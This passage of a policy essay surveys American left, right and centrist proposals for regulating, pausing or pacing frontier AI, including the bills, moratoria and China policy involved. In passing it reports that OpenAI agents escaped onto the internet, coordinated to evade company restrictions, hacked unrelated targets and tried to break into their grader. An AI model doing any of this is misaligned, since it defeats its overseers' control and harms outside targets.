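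The bill regulates the release of AI models but not their training. A lab could keep building more capable models while officials tested its last one, although a long wait would delay the income that pays for the next. The GUARD Act, another bill from the same two senators, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. It would do more to address the harms Kremer describes but would not affect the pace of development.

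Other Republicans want states to be able to regulate AI. In June 2025 Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led 17 Republican governors in opposing the ban on state AI laws. Yingling gave a traditional conservative reason to agree with them, which is that the federal government should not be alone in responding to such a fast-changing technology. Other conservatives support Trump's call for one federal standard. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pro-Trump Group Wades Into GOP Battle Over AI Regulation* describes a six-figure advertising campaign for that standard by Building America's Future, a conservative nonprofit.

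States can regulate frontier models too. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed requiring their developers to publish plans for protecting the public and children. The White House told the state's legislators that it categorically opposed the proposal. For Fiefia and many other state-level Republicans, federalism and safety were both reasons to support state regulation of AI.

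Libertarian Republicans fit less easily into this camp. Thomas Massie of Kentucky was one of two House Republicans to vote against the budget bill that contained the ban on state AI laws, though he objected mainly to the bill's cost. He has worked with Democrats for more than a decade against warrantless searches of Americans' data. Axios reports that Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, hopes to build on that sort of alliance by limiting what data brokers can collect. Someone with Massie's record has good reason to fear both companies that hold people's data and an agency with access to those companies' most powerful models. He might therefore support privacy laws but vote against Hawley's testing programme.

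### What they say about China

Nicastro wrote in The American Conservative on September 16, 2026, that the White House uses China as a "master rationale" against any restraint. Pat Buchanan and others founded the magazine in 2002 to oppose the coming war in Iraq, whose supporters also said that a foreign threat left no time for doubts. But distrusting Trump's officials doesn't refute their argument, because China could still pull ahead even if they exaggerate the danger.

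Miller responds that America and China are "racing off a cliff", and that once both countries see this they will not be tempted to cheat on a ban. He would be right if each government believed that superintelligence would destroy its builder, because neither would then want to build it whatever the other did. But if Beijing thought it had a decent chance of keeping control, being the only country with superintelligence might look better than a ban. China would then have a reason to cheat, and America would need a way to catch it. Miller's solution therefore depends on persuading both governments of a danger that many experts consider unlikely. He thinks Xi Jinping might be persuaded, since the Communist Party would lose power to a superintelligence it had built.

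Dugan would rely less on shared fear. He wants Republicans to negotiate a "grand bargain" with China that keeps the best models classified and below superintelligence, enforced by the threat of war. He argues that Trump has more leverage than a Democrat would, because Taiwan needs American natural gas and helium. But he would also give constitutional protection to decentralised AI, which many people run on their own machines, and he expects it to get most of the way to the frontier. Such a large exception would make the limit difficult to enforce against anyone.

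Most of the populist right says America can restrain its companies and still beat China. According to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*, signatories of the May letter want the country to lead the world in AI, but responsibly. The America First Policy Institute, which is more supportive of rapid development, warns that "in the process of beating China, we cannot become China" by using AI for censorship and mass surveillance.

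In October 2026 Humans First turned this position into a platform, the "America First AI Policy", which combines stronger guardrails at home with limits on technology exports and visas (Gold 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Export controls are the group's best reply to the charge of unilateral disarmament. If testing delays American labs, denying China advanced chips could delay Chinese labs too. In January 2025 Hawley had similarly proposed banning American companies from AI research with Chinese ones.

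Visa restrictions could work against that aim. They appeal to people who want to protect American jobs, and they also have a security rationale. The same week, Hashim and Irwin reported that the FBI had arrested an alleged spy at OpenAI, a Saudi national. But American labs rely heavily on foreigners. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, found that in 2022 about 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had a first degree from China, slightly more than had one from the United States. Screening a few people with ties to foreign governments would do American labs little harm. Broad restrictions would slow the labs and might send some of their best researchers to Chinese competitors, the outcome hawks fear from a unilateral slowdown.

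### How far they would slow AI

Some conservatives have gone beyond testing and called for a halt. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed it, as did Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

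Both broadcasters also backed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026, which repeats the demand for a ban and has passages on families and communities. Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders were on the same side. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that this was "the only issue" on which the four were "fighting for the same thing".

The October 2025 statement is a single sentence that does not mention China or specify who would enforce the ban on superintelligence. It also does not specify how close to superintelligence a lab may get, so a company could support it and still train larger models for years, as long as it said none was superintelligent. Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose any AI arms control, would ask how an inspector could tell whether a model was superintelligent.

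Conservatives in this camp disagree about how fast frontier models should be developed. Miller would shut down work on superintelligence at once. Bannon supports both a ban on superintelligence and a government veto over new releases. Hawley's bill would create the veto and leave the ban for later, while Yingling wanted only to let the states act sooner. Kremer's group has asked for government approval of dangerous models, but it puts much of its effort into data centres and has not campaigned for a pause in training.

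They agree much more about protecting children and holding companies responsible for the damage their products do. These causes are also easier to win. The Inquirer reports that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found that the public ranked extinction lowest among its worries about AI, behind jobs and relationships. Miller had noticed the same thing in his audiences. An organiser who wants a crowd will talk about chatbots and electricity bills, and the people who come may then support laws that have no effect on the next frontier model.

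Public First Action, an AI safety group, announced a $15 million campaign for Republicans who had backed guardrails, beginning with Hawley, Tom Cotton, Ashley Moody and Byron Donalds, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. Anthropic backs the group, so populists who accuse AI companies of buying politicians will have to explain why Anthropic's money is different.

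Towns that vote against data centres because of water, noise and power bills could slow frontier models, even though Kremer's group rejects a blanket moratorium. Companies can build elsewhere if one town refuses, but if enough towns do, companies will have less compute than they planned, with no treaty to restrain China in return.

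## The left's case for a pause and public control

Bernie Sanders wants Congress to stop data centres across the country, instead of leaving towns to turn them down one at a time. He also wants it to pause advanced AI, ban superintelligence and give the public half the shares of the largest AI companies. On December 2, 2026, he told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, notes that only a president can formally declare one, and no vote followed the speech. But Democrats take over the Senate in January, when Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill. He is also in line to chair the committee on health, education and labour, where he could call hearings.

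### Who decides and who pays

Common Dreams quotes Sanders asking whether Americans are comfortable with a few "enormously wealthy and powerful men" shaping humanity's future without democratic oversight. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he also argues that because AI "is built on the collective knowledge of humanity", humanity should share the wealth. Labs did train their models on books, articles and code by millions of people, most of whom never agreed to it. That is a good reason to share the profits, but not a reason to slow down. Sanders would also pay the money only to Americans, although his argument applies to all of humanity.

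Sanders also expects workers to bear the losses. A report from his office in October 2025 warned that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs, about 60 percent of the total. That figure is weak evidence, because his staff got it partly by asking ChatGPT how much of each occupation AI could replace. A Massachusetts Institute of Technology study cited by The Independent put the share of replaceable jobs at a little over 11 percent, which is also an estimate of what AI could do, not a forecast of layoffs. Most of Sanders's complaint would still apply if one worker in nine lost a job while a few shareholders kept the gains.

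Communities near data centres have a more immediate grievance, because a utility that builds power plants and lines for a data centre may spread the cost over all its customers. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* reports that from August 2025 towns and counties in states including Missouri, Indiana and Georgia passed temporary bans. In June 2026 Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban by ballot, which the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI* describes as probably the first.

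The last part of the case relies on the companies' own admissions. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes how more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The release also cites promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if their technology advanced beyond their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023.

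In August 2026, Sanders asked the heads of all three companies to keep those promises. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development* (2026) reports that he threatened to legislate if they didn't. Those promises are the left's best answer to anyone who calls a pause extreme, because the companies had already accepted the principle of pausing. But they had reserved the right to decide when the danger was great enough, and Sanders wants to take that decision away from them.

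Sanders concedes that the fears may prove misplaced, but he told the Senate, "I would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). National-security hawks could say the same to oppose a pause, since they think pausing is the reckless choice.

### The bill against new data centres

*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office in March 2026, called the bill he was announcing with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". The bill itself, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would instead halt data center construction. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale". It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts, enough for roughly 16,000 homes, if it has the liquid cooling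 or dense power supply that AI chips need.

From the day the bill became law, nobody could start, continue or upgrade such a site. The bill doesn't define "upgrade", but replacing old chips with better ones would plausibly count. Labs could still find more efficient training methods, but they could hardly add to their compute inside the United States.

To lift the halt, Congress would have to pass laws that do all of the following:

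- make the government review and approve AI products before release
- prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the companies' wealth with the public
- keep new data centres from raising electricity bills, harming the environment or worsening climate change
- let affected communities reject a data centre, and deny it any government subsidy
- guarantee union jobs at data centres, with strong labour standards

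One of those laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium. Because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, 41 senators could keep a halt meant to be temporary in place for years. But no Congress can bind a later one, so opponents of the halt could repeal it without meeting any of the conditions if they won enough votes. The list is best read as an opening offer in a negotiation over what the left wants from the industry.

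The bill doesn't mention China. It would ban exports of AI computing hardware to every country without laws comparable to those on the list. That would certainly cut off China, but also Britain and Japan, and on the first day the United States itself would lack the required laws. A country could regain access to American chips by passing similar laws, so the export ban is conditional. The halt on construction is unilateral because it would not depend on anything China did.

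The bill's sponsors justify a unilateral halt with statements that support a mutual slowdown. Their findings quote Demis Hassabis, who said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too, and Dario Amodei, who was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

### Would construction move abroad?

The most common objection is that companies would build the same data centres somewhere else. America would lose the jobs, the tax revenue and some control over the technology, and the world would have just as much AI. Watson argues more broadly that America's rivals would pull ahead.

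The export ban answers the first charge fairly well. A company that moved its project to the Persian Gulf would still need American-designed chips, and it couldn't legally get them. Enforcement would be hard, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best ones, and they can go straight from Taiwan to the buyer. But the Commerce Department already claims authority over many such sales, and the bill would give it a reason to use that authority widely.

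Watson's charge is harder to answer. China makes its own AI chips, which would appeal more to allies whom Washington had just cut off. The sponsors, whom Watson quotes, reply that they want to end an international contest, whether to wipe out jobs fastest or to build the first AI that "destroys the planet". That reply is strong if the danger is extinction, since the winner would die too, but it is weaker on jobs. If Chinese companies automated first and undersold their American competitors, American workers could lose their jobs anyway, without a share in the profits.

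### Public ownership

Sanders has a separate plan for the profits. The bill he introduced on June 18 would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, paid in stock, on the largest AI companies. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office, estimates that the shares would be worth $7 trillion. An annual dividend of 5 percent would come to $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American. The model is Alaska, which invests part of its oil revenue and sends residents a yearly cheque.

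New companies would owe the tax once their annual AI sales reached $200 million, according to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Companies such as Google that have both AI and other businesses would have to separate them, so that the public received a stake only in the AI business.

Seven commissioners would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. With half the votes, the commissioners could normally block a dangerous project, but they would need support from other shareholders to order a safe one.

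A public stake has support well beyond the left. AP reports that Trump and Sam Altman have both shown interest in one, though neither has proposed anything near half. The Center Square quotes a policy analyst who called the plan "nutty" and others who expected AI companies to move offshore. That risk is real for a start-up nearing $200 million in sales, because its founders could avoid losing half the company by incorporating elsewhere.

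I'm not sure public owners would slow AI development. Sanders says that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down", and the commission would give them a way. A lab that slows alone loses ground to its competitors, but a shareholder with half of every large American lab could press all of them to slow together. However, the same shareholder would be responsible for a cheque to every household, and a pause would shrink that cheque. Alaskan politicians have found it very hard to cut the cheque their state sends to residents, and the commissioners might be more eager for growth than the labs' founders.

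Sanders's announcement of the plan doesn't mention China. The tax would fall only on American companies, but it would not be a slowdown unless the commission chose to make it one.

### The pause on advanced AI and the ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Greg Casar wrote the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders wants to revive in January. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would make developers of advanced AI pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written safety rules. They could then resume, with the department's approval for each release, but the bill would permanently ban anyone from building superintelligence.

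The permanent ban may be stricter than its name suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines "superintelligence" as any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first criterion might cover a model about as capable as an ordinary office worker, so labs that expect to reach that level soon would gain little from the end of the pause.

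The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among these the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Models can already deceive people, so regulators would have to decide how much deception would trigger the ban. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which normally means the government dissolves them.

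Some people who work at the labs want the law anyway. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and says "we shouldn't be playing such games." Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks the most likely result of the present course is an existential catastrophe.

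The length of the pause would depend partly on a president who opposes it. Trump could end it by appointing a friendly secretary who quickly wrote weak rules, but if he left the department empty, the pause would continue. The sponsors have therefore given their main opponent a reason to build the regulator they want, but no reason to make it a good one.

The bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence through treaties, work with allies, and export controls. Sanders has also urged Trump to negotiate limits with Xi Jinping. But the domestic pause would begin whether or not China agreed to anything.

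Casar knows that critics, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause before any international agreement. He answered that companies don't set rules by their own risk tolerance "in any other industry". That is a good argument against self-regulation, but it does not address the objection, because a country can regulate an industry like food trucks without worrying that a rival country will overtake it.

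### Slotkin's pause

Elissa Slotkin is a less obvious supporter of a halt. She worked for the CIA and the Pentagon before entering Congress, and she has long pressed for a harder line on technology sales to China. When Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip there, she and seven other Democratic senators called the decision "a colossal economic and national security failure", according to her office's *Slotkin, Colleagues, Voice Opposition to President Trump’s Authorization to Sell NVIDIA H200*.

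In December 2026 Slotkin told Popli that she wanted an immediate pause on both data centres and advanced models, together with a halt to chip sales to China. In one way this went further than Sanders, who has separate bills on data centres and on advanced models. Her plan also includes an oversight agency and an "AI Bill of Rights", according to *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects* (McNamara, 2026). She blamed Republicans for the delay, saying they "had their shot and they did absolutely nothing."

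Her pause is also unilateral, since an immediate halt can't wait for China's consent. But her plan deals with China more directly than either of Sanders's bills, which would treat it as one country among many. She would try to slow China by force while America stopped voluntarily. Hawks rarely mention that a pause might also slow Chinese labs. If those labs rely partly on distillation for their speed, having fewer new American models to copy would hold them back. They would still have their own chips and researchers, so they would probably keep advancing, and the American lead would shrink for as long as the pause lasted.

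Slotkin defends her plan by comparing AI to nuclear technology. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) quotes her saying that the country has experience taking a dangerous new concept and "putting left and right limits around it". The history of nuclear technology is a better precedent for the public control in her plan than for the pause. In 1946 Congress put the technology under civilian government control, and a joint committee like the one she wants for AI oversaw it. But the United States kept building bombs, and within six years it had tested a far more powerful one.

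### What divides the left

These proposals bring together people who want different things, and who would be satisfied at different points.

Organised labour wants bargaining power and a share of the gains. This divides it over data centres, because construction unions have welcomed the work. The moratorium bill would stop their current jobs in exchange for well-paid union jobs once the halt ends.

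Environmental groups object to the electricity and water that data centres use and the emissions they cause. In December 2025 more than 200 advocacy groups called for a national halt to new data centres. A company could meet most of their demands by paying for its own clean electricity and using little water, without any restriction on the models it trains.

Antitrust supporters, who want to break up concentrated power, can welcome the part of Sanders's ownership plan that separates AI from other businesses. But the plan would also give all the leading labs the same half-owner, and common ownership usually worries them. They disagree more deeply with people who fear a catastrophe, because more competition among labs would weaken the "oligarchs" but also make each lab more afraid to slow down.

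Civil-rights advocates are most concerned with what AI already does to people. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez made their case in June when she introduced the House version of the moratorium bill with nine Democratic cosponsors. In her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), she talks about sexual deepfakes of women and children, rising electric bills, and immigration agents using AI for surveillance. The "existential harm" she mentions is to "our society", and none of her examples involves a machine escaping control. Sanders, by contrast, told the Senate in December that he was "increasingly terrified" of AI becoming smarter than people.

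Some researchers think that fears like his do damage. When the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, replied that the letter was distracting the public with hypothetical risks. They argued that the real harms came from companies that exploited workers, took people's data and flooded the world with synthetic text. They wanted laws that made companies disclose how they built their systems and take responsibility for the results. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna added that predictions of doom help the industry by making its products seem more powerful than they are.

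Part of that argument has held up poorly, because Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability was not hypothetical. Their worry about priorities is still fair. A ban on superintelligence would not help someone a faulty algorithm had rejected for a job, and it could let politicians feel they had dealt with AI. But a legislator can vote for both kinds of law, and the moratorium bill itself covers both kinds of harm.

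Other Democrats don't want a pause. George Whitesides, a California congressman, is starting a House caucus on AI safety with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Newsweek quotes Whitesides calling the choice between doing nothing and banning AI "a false choice". That is a little unfair to Casar, who was enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs and said his bill would not pause all AI. Still, a pause on every advanced model is broader than the "targeted solutions" Whitesides wants, which would let innovation continue.

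Two governors whom ABC News lists as possible 2028 presidential candidates have also backed regulation. In September, Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. That month Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which both countries could accept without stopping work on frontier models.

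## The case for safety rules at home and limits on China

Some Republicans agree with the Democrats who want rules without a pause. The most developed plan for this position comes from Dario Amodei, the head of an AI company, who thinks America can slow its own labs if it also slows China's.

He would still back a verifiable global pause, but according to Newsweek he thinks one is unlikely. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), however, he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. If he stopped believing that, he writes, Anthropic would stop. The two statements are hard to reconcile fully. He would apparently sign a global pause if offered one, but he isn't going to spend much effort seeking it.

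### How the steps depend on each other

Amodei used to think a slowdown was pointless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the models of 2023 were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous AI, just as studying bacteria would teach them little about human psychology. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study those failures directly. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. Amodei thinks one or two extra years of safety research, before models become much more capable, would greatly reduce the danger.

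His September plan has three steps: outside evaluators at every frontier lab with the same access as employees, shared safety standards and limits on pace among companies in democracies, and talks with China while export controls stay in place. He says the steps needn't happen in strict order, but the second depends on the first, because a lab can train a model and use it internally without outsiders knowing, and no company will hold back if it has to take its rivals' word that they are doing the same. Bank regulators sometimes post supervisors inside banks for a similar reason. The second step also needs the US government's help, since competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law.

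How far the companies could slow down depends on China. Amodei would not let democracies slow by more than their lead, yet he wants a year or two for safety work. If the lead is only months, America has to lengthen it. He would do that with chip controls, action against distillation and much better security at the labs. Chip controls slow China's own training, while the other two make it harder for China to copy American models. Security may matter most, because the theft of a lab's best unreleased model could erase the lead overnight. Giving outside evaluators the same access as employees makes security a little harder, because spies could try to recruit them too.

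Under this plan, America would slow down before China had agreed to anything, so the slowdown would be unilateral, though limited. It would become mutual only if the third step succeeded.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, makes a similar case. It wants tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and it thinks a longer lead would give the United States time and bargaining power. It also proposes preparing for a deal by funding research on verification and coordinating construction of a data centre that inspectors could fully check.

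It is unclear whether the government could order a slowdown under existing law. Nuala O'Connor, an expert on technology governance, told Newsweek she was unsure whether any legal mechanism for one exists. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that Washington could require pacing today with almost no preparation, starting with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those used only inside companies. This addresses whether pacing is practical but leaves O'Connor's legal question open. A new law would settle it.

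In his November essay, Amodei says such a law should include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" to stop AI from entirely taking over the work of building its successors, and some way to control the overall pace of frontier AI development.

### Bills from June to October

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, who had argued against the 2023 pause, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In exchange, it would bar states from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the 269-page draft also required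 audits of the leading labs twice a year, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Obernolte tried again on July 23 with the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, cosponsored. It would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill still aims to replace a patchwork of state rules with one national standard.

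Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored a narrower bipartisan bill that came out the same week. He wants every AI company to have a "kill switch", and the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Officials could also restrict a model without shutting it down, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). The bill deals with models that have already gone wrong and would do little to slow the training of new ones. A company also couldn't switch off copies that other people had downloaded or stolen.

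In September, negotiators in the Senate were working on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cites a Reuters report that the draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate commerce committee until January, has described his bipartisan effort in terms of catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. He will probably want light regulation elsewhere, since in 2025 he introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, is in line to replace him as chair. The six principles for AI law that she published in October cover catastrophic risks along with other harms (Senate Commerce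 Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). A narrow bill on weapons of mass destruction might therefore suit them both.

### The bills that followed the midterms

On November 19, House members released two plans that would leave stronger state laws in place. Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah outlined the SAFE AI Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, the act would require safety plans and incident reports, impose civil penalties for violations, and provide emergency power to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

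The sponsors of SAFE released a full draft on December 2. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the MONITOR Act the same week. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in who does the testing and how much companies must do.

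| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests the models | What companies would face |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, possible limits on pace, and liability when a model harms outsiders in ways its developer didn't intend |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
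| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | A licensing system, with government approval before release |

Only SAFE deals directly with the pace of development. It would let officials make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limits on what goes into a model, such as compute. Officials could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim thinks would in effect let them ban fully automated AI research. That comes close to Amodei's speed limit. But the clause permits limits without requiring them, so an administration that opposed a slowdown could choose not to impose any.

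Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary would get the emergency power almost at once. If Amodei was right in September that a dangerous swarm of agents was six to twelve months away, most of the rules would take effect too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had already compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a whole day to say hello.

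### A caucus and a joint committee

George Whitesides is founding the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. The caucus will be useful for recruiting votes, but it will have no power to require or enforce anything. Moran has written that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. Beyer also sponsors SAFE, which so far has one Republican supporter.

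Elissa Slotkin's proposed joint committee, with members from both parties and both chambers, could do more. It would be modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which could send its own bills to the floor. The law also required the civilian agency in charge of atomic energy to keep that committee fully informed. Several committees now compete for control of AI bills, so a single expert body might save a good deal of time. But the atomic committee became one of nuclear power's strongest promoters, and Congress abolished it in 1977. An AI committee that relied on the industry for its expertise could also end up promoting that industry.

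### The bargain over state laws

Illinois now has a frontier-model law much like those of California and New York, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute. A federal law with similar duties would change little for the companies at first. The fight over preemption is mostly about what the states may do next.

Under Obernolte's June draft, companies would accept federal audits in return for a single rulebook. The limits on state regulation would last three years, which made the offer easier for Democrats to consider, because states could act again if the federal standard turned out to be weak. But the draft would also have stopped states from enforcing laws they had already passed. Three years is also a long time in this field, since the best model three years before the draft was GPT-4.

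Many supporters of safety rules refuse the trade. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined groups including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies in a letter asking Senate leaders for a strong minimum standard from Congress that wouldn't replace good state laws with weaker federal ones. Maloy also wants to leave room for Utah's own safeguards, so this isn't only a Democratic position.

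Anthropic supports letting states regulate AI, but also supports some federal limits on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei saying that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. A draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress in October would override some state laws. This can be consistent with Amodei's position, since he said "most areas" rather than all.

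Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who worries about AI catastrophe, would allow preemption of state laws on everyday matters such as deepfakes and child safety but not on frontier models. Trump's planned bill would have done nearly the reverse, since it exempted state laws on child safety. People who support "limited preemption" can therefore disagree about which laws it should cover.

The midterms made a trade less attractive to Democrats. Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte is no longer formally on it, though she says they are still talking. But Democrats will need Republican votes to get most bills through the Senate, and Trump can veto what passes. He might accept some oversight, because the White House's "SI Force" (SI stands for "super intelligence") has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. He has wanted preemption since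 at least 2025, so he will probably ask for some of it in return for signing. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

### Spending the lead

A hawk could accept every chip control that Amodei proposes and still ask why America should give up the resulting advantage by slowing down. If Chris Brose of Anduril is right that each generation of models helps to build the next, a speed limit on self-improvement would restrict the process that makes a lead grow. A slowdown would also delay American developers immediately, while chip controls take a while to have an effect, and people disagree about how well they work.

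Amodei replies that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He also thinks rapid AI self-improvement, the hawks' best reason for speed, is a reason for a limit because it could escape human control.

The objection about timing is harder to answer. Regulators could tie the limits to the size of the lead and relax them if China caught up, and SAFE's flexible wording seems to allow that. But they would first have to know how big the lead is, which is difficult when labs in both countries can keep their best models private.

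Some supporters of pacing are asking for less than a slowdown. In July, staff at the leading labs signed a letter calling for tools that would help the world pace AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause", only the ability to slow down later. Building that ability should reduce the lead only slightly, so hawks have much less reason to oppose it than to oppose a slowdown.

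### Whose rules?

Thomas Massie, the Kentucky Republican who is leaving Congress, objects that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and then fund the politicians who vote on them. He doesn't expect Congress to "bite the hand that feeds it". Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, makes a related complaint from the left in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees with Amodei that competition for profit makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leading company has the most to gain from a rule that slows everyone down.

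Anthropic's draft bill, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), gives them some evidence. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Labs could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the findings.

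That threshold would exclude mass unemployment and most harms that build up slowly. It would also have given Anthropic a good argument against the ban on Fable 5 a few months earlier. Anthropic says the draft only turns what it has publicly advocated since June into legal text. After that ban, the company can fairly ask for clearer limits on officials, but it also has an obvious interest in making those limits strict.

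The best reply to Massie is that lawmakers have since written stronger legislation. SAFE would put government evaluators inside the labs instead of relying on evaluators the labs might pay, and it would make developers liable for a wider range of harm. Amodei also says that obeying a safety law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. But none of these bills has passed, and lobbyists will have months to weaken them.

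Massie hopes for a president and cabinet willing to break the industry's hold. Officials did overrule Anthropic over Fable 5, but some libertarians disliked that even more than they would have disliked regulation.

### Whether limits on China feed the race

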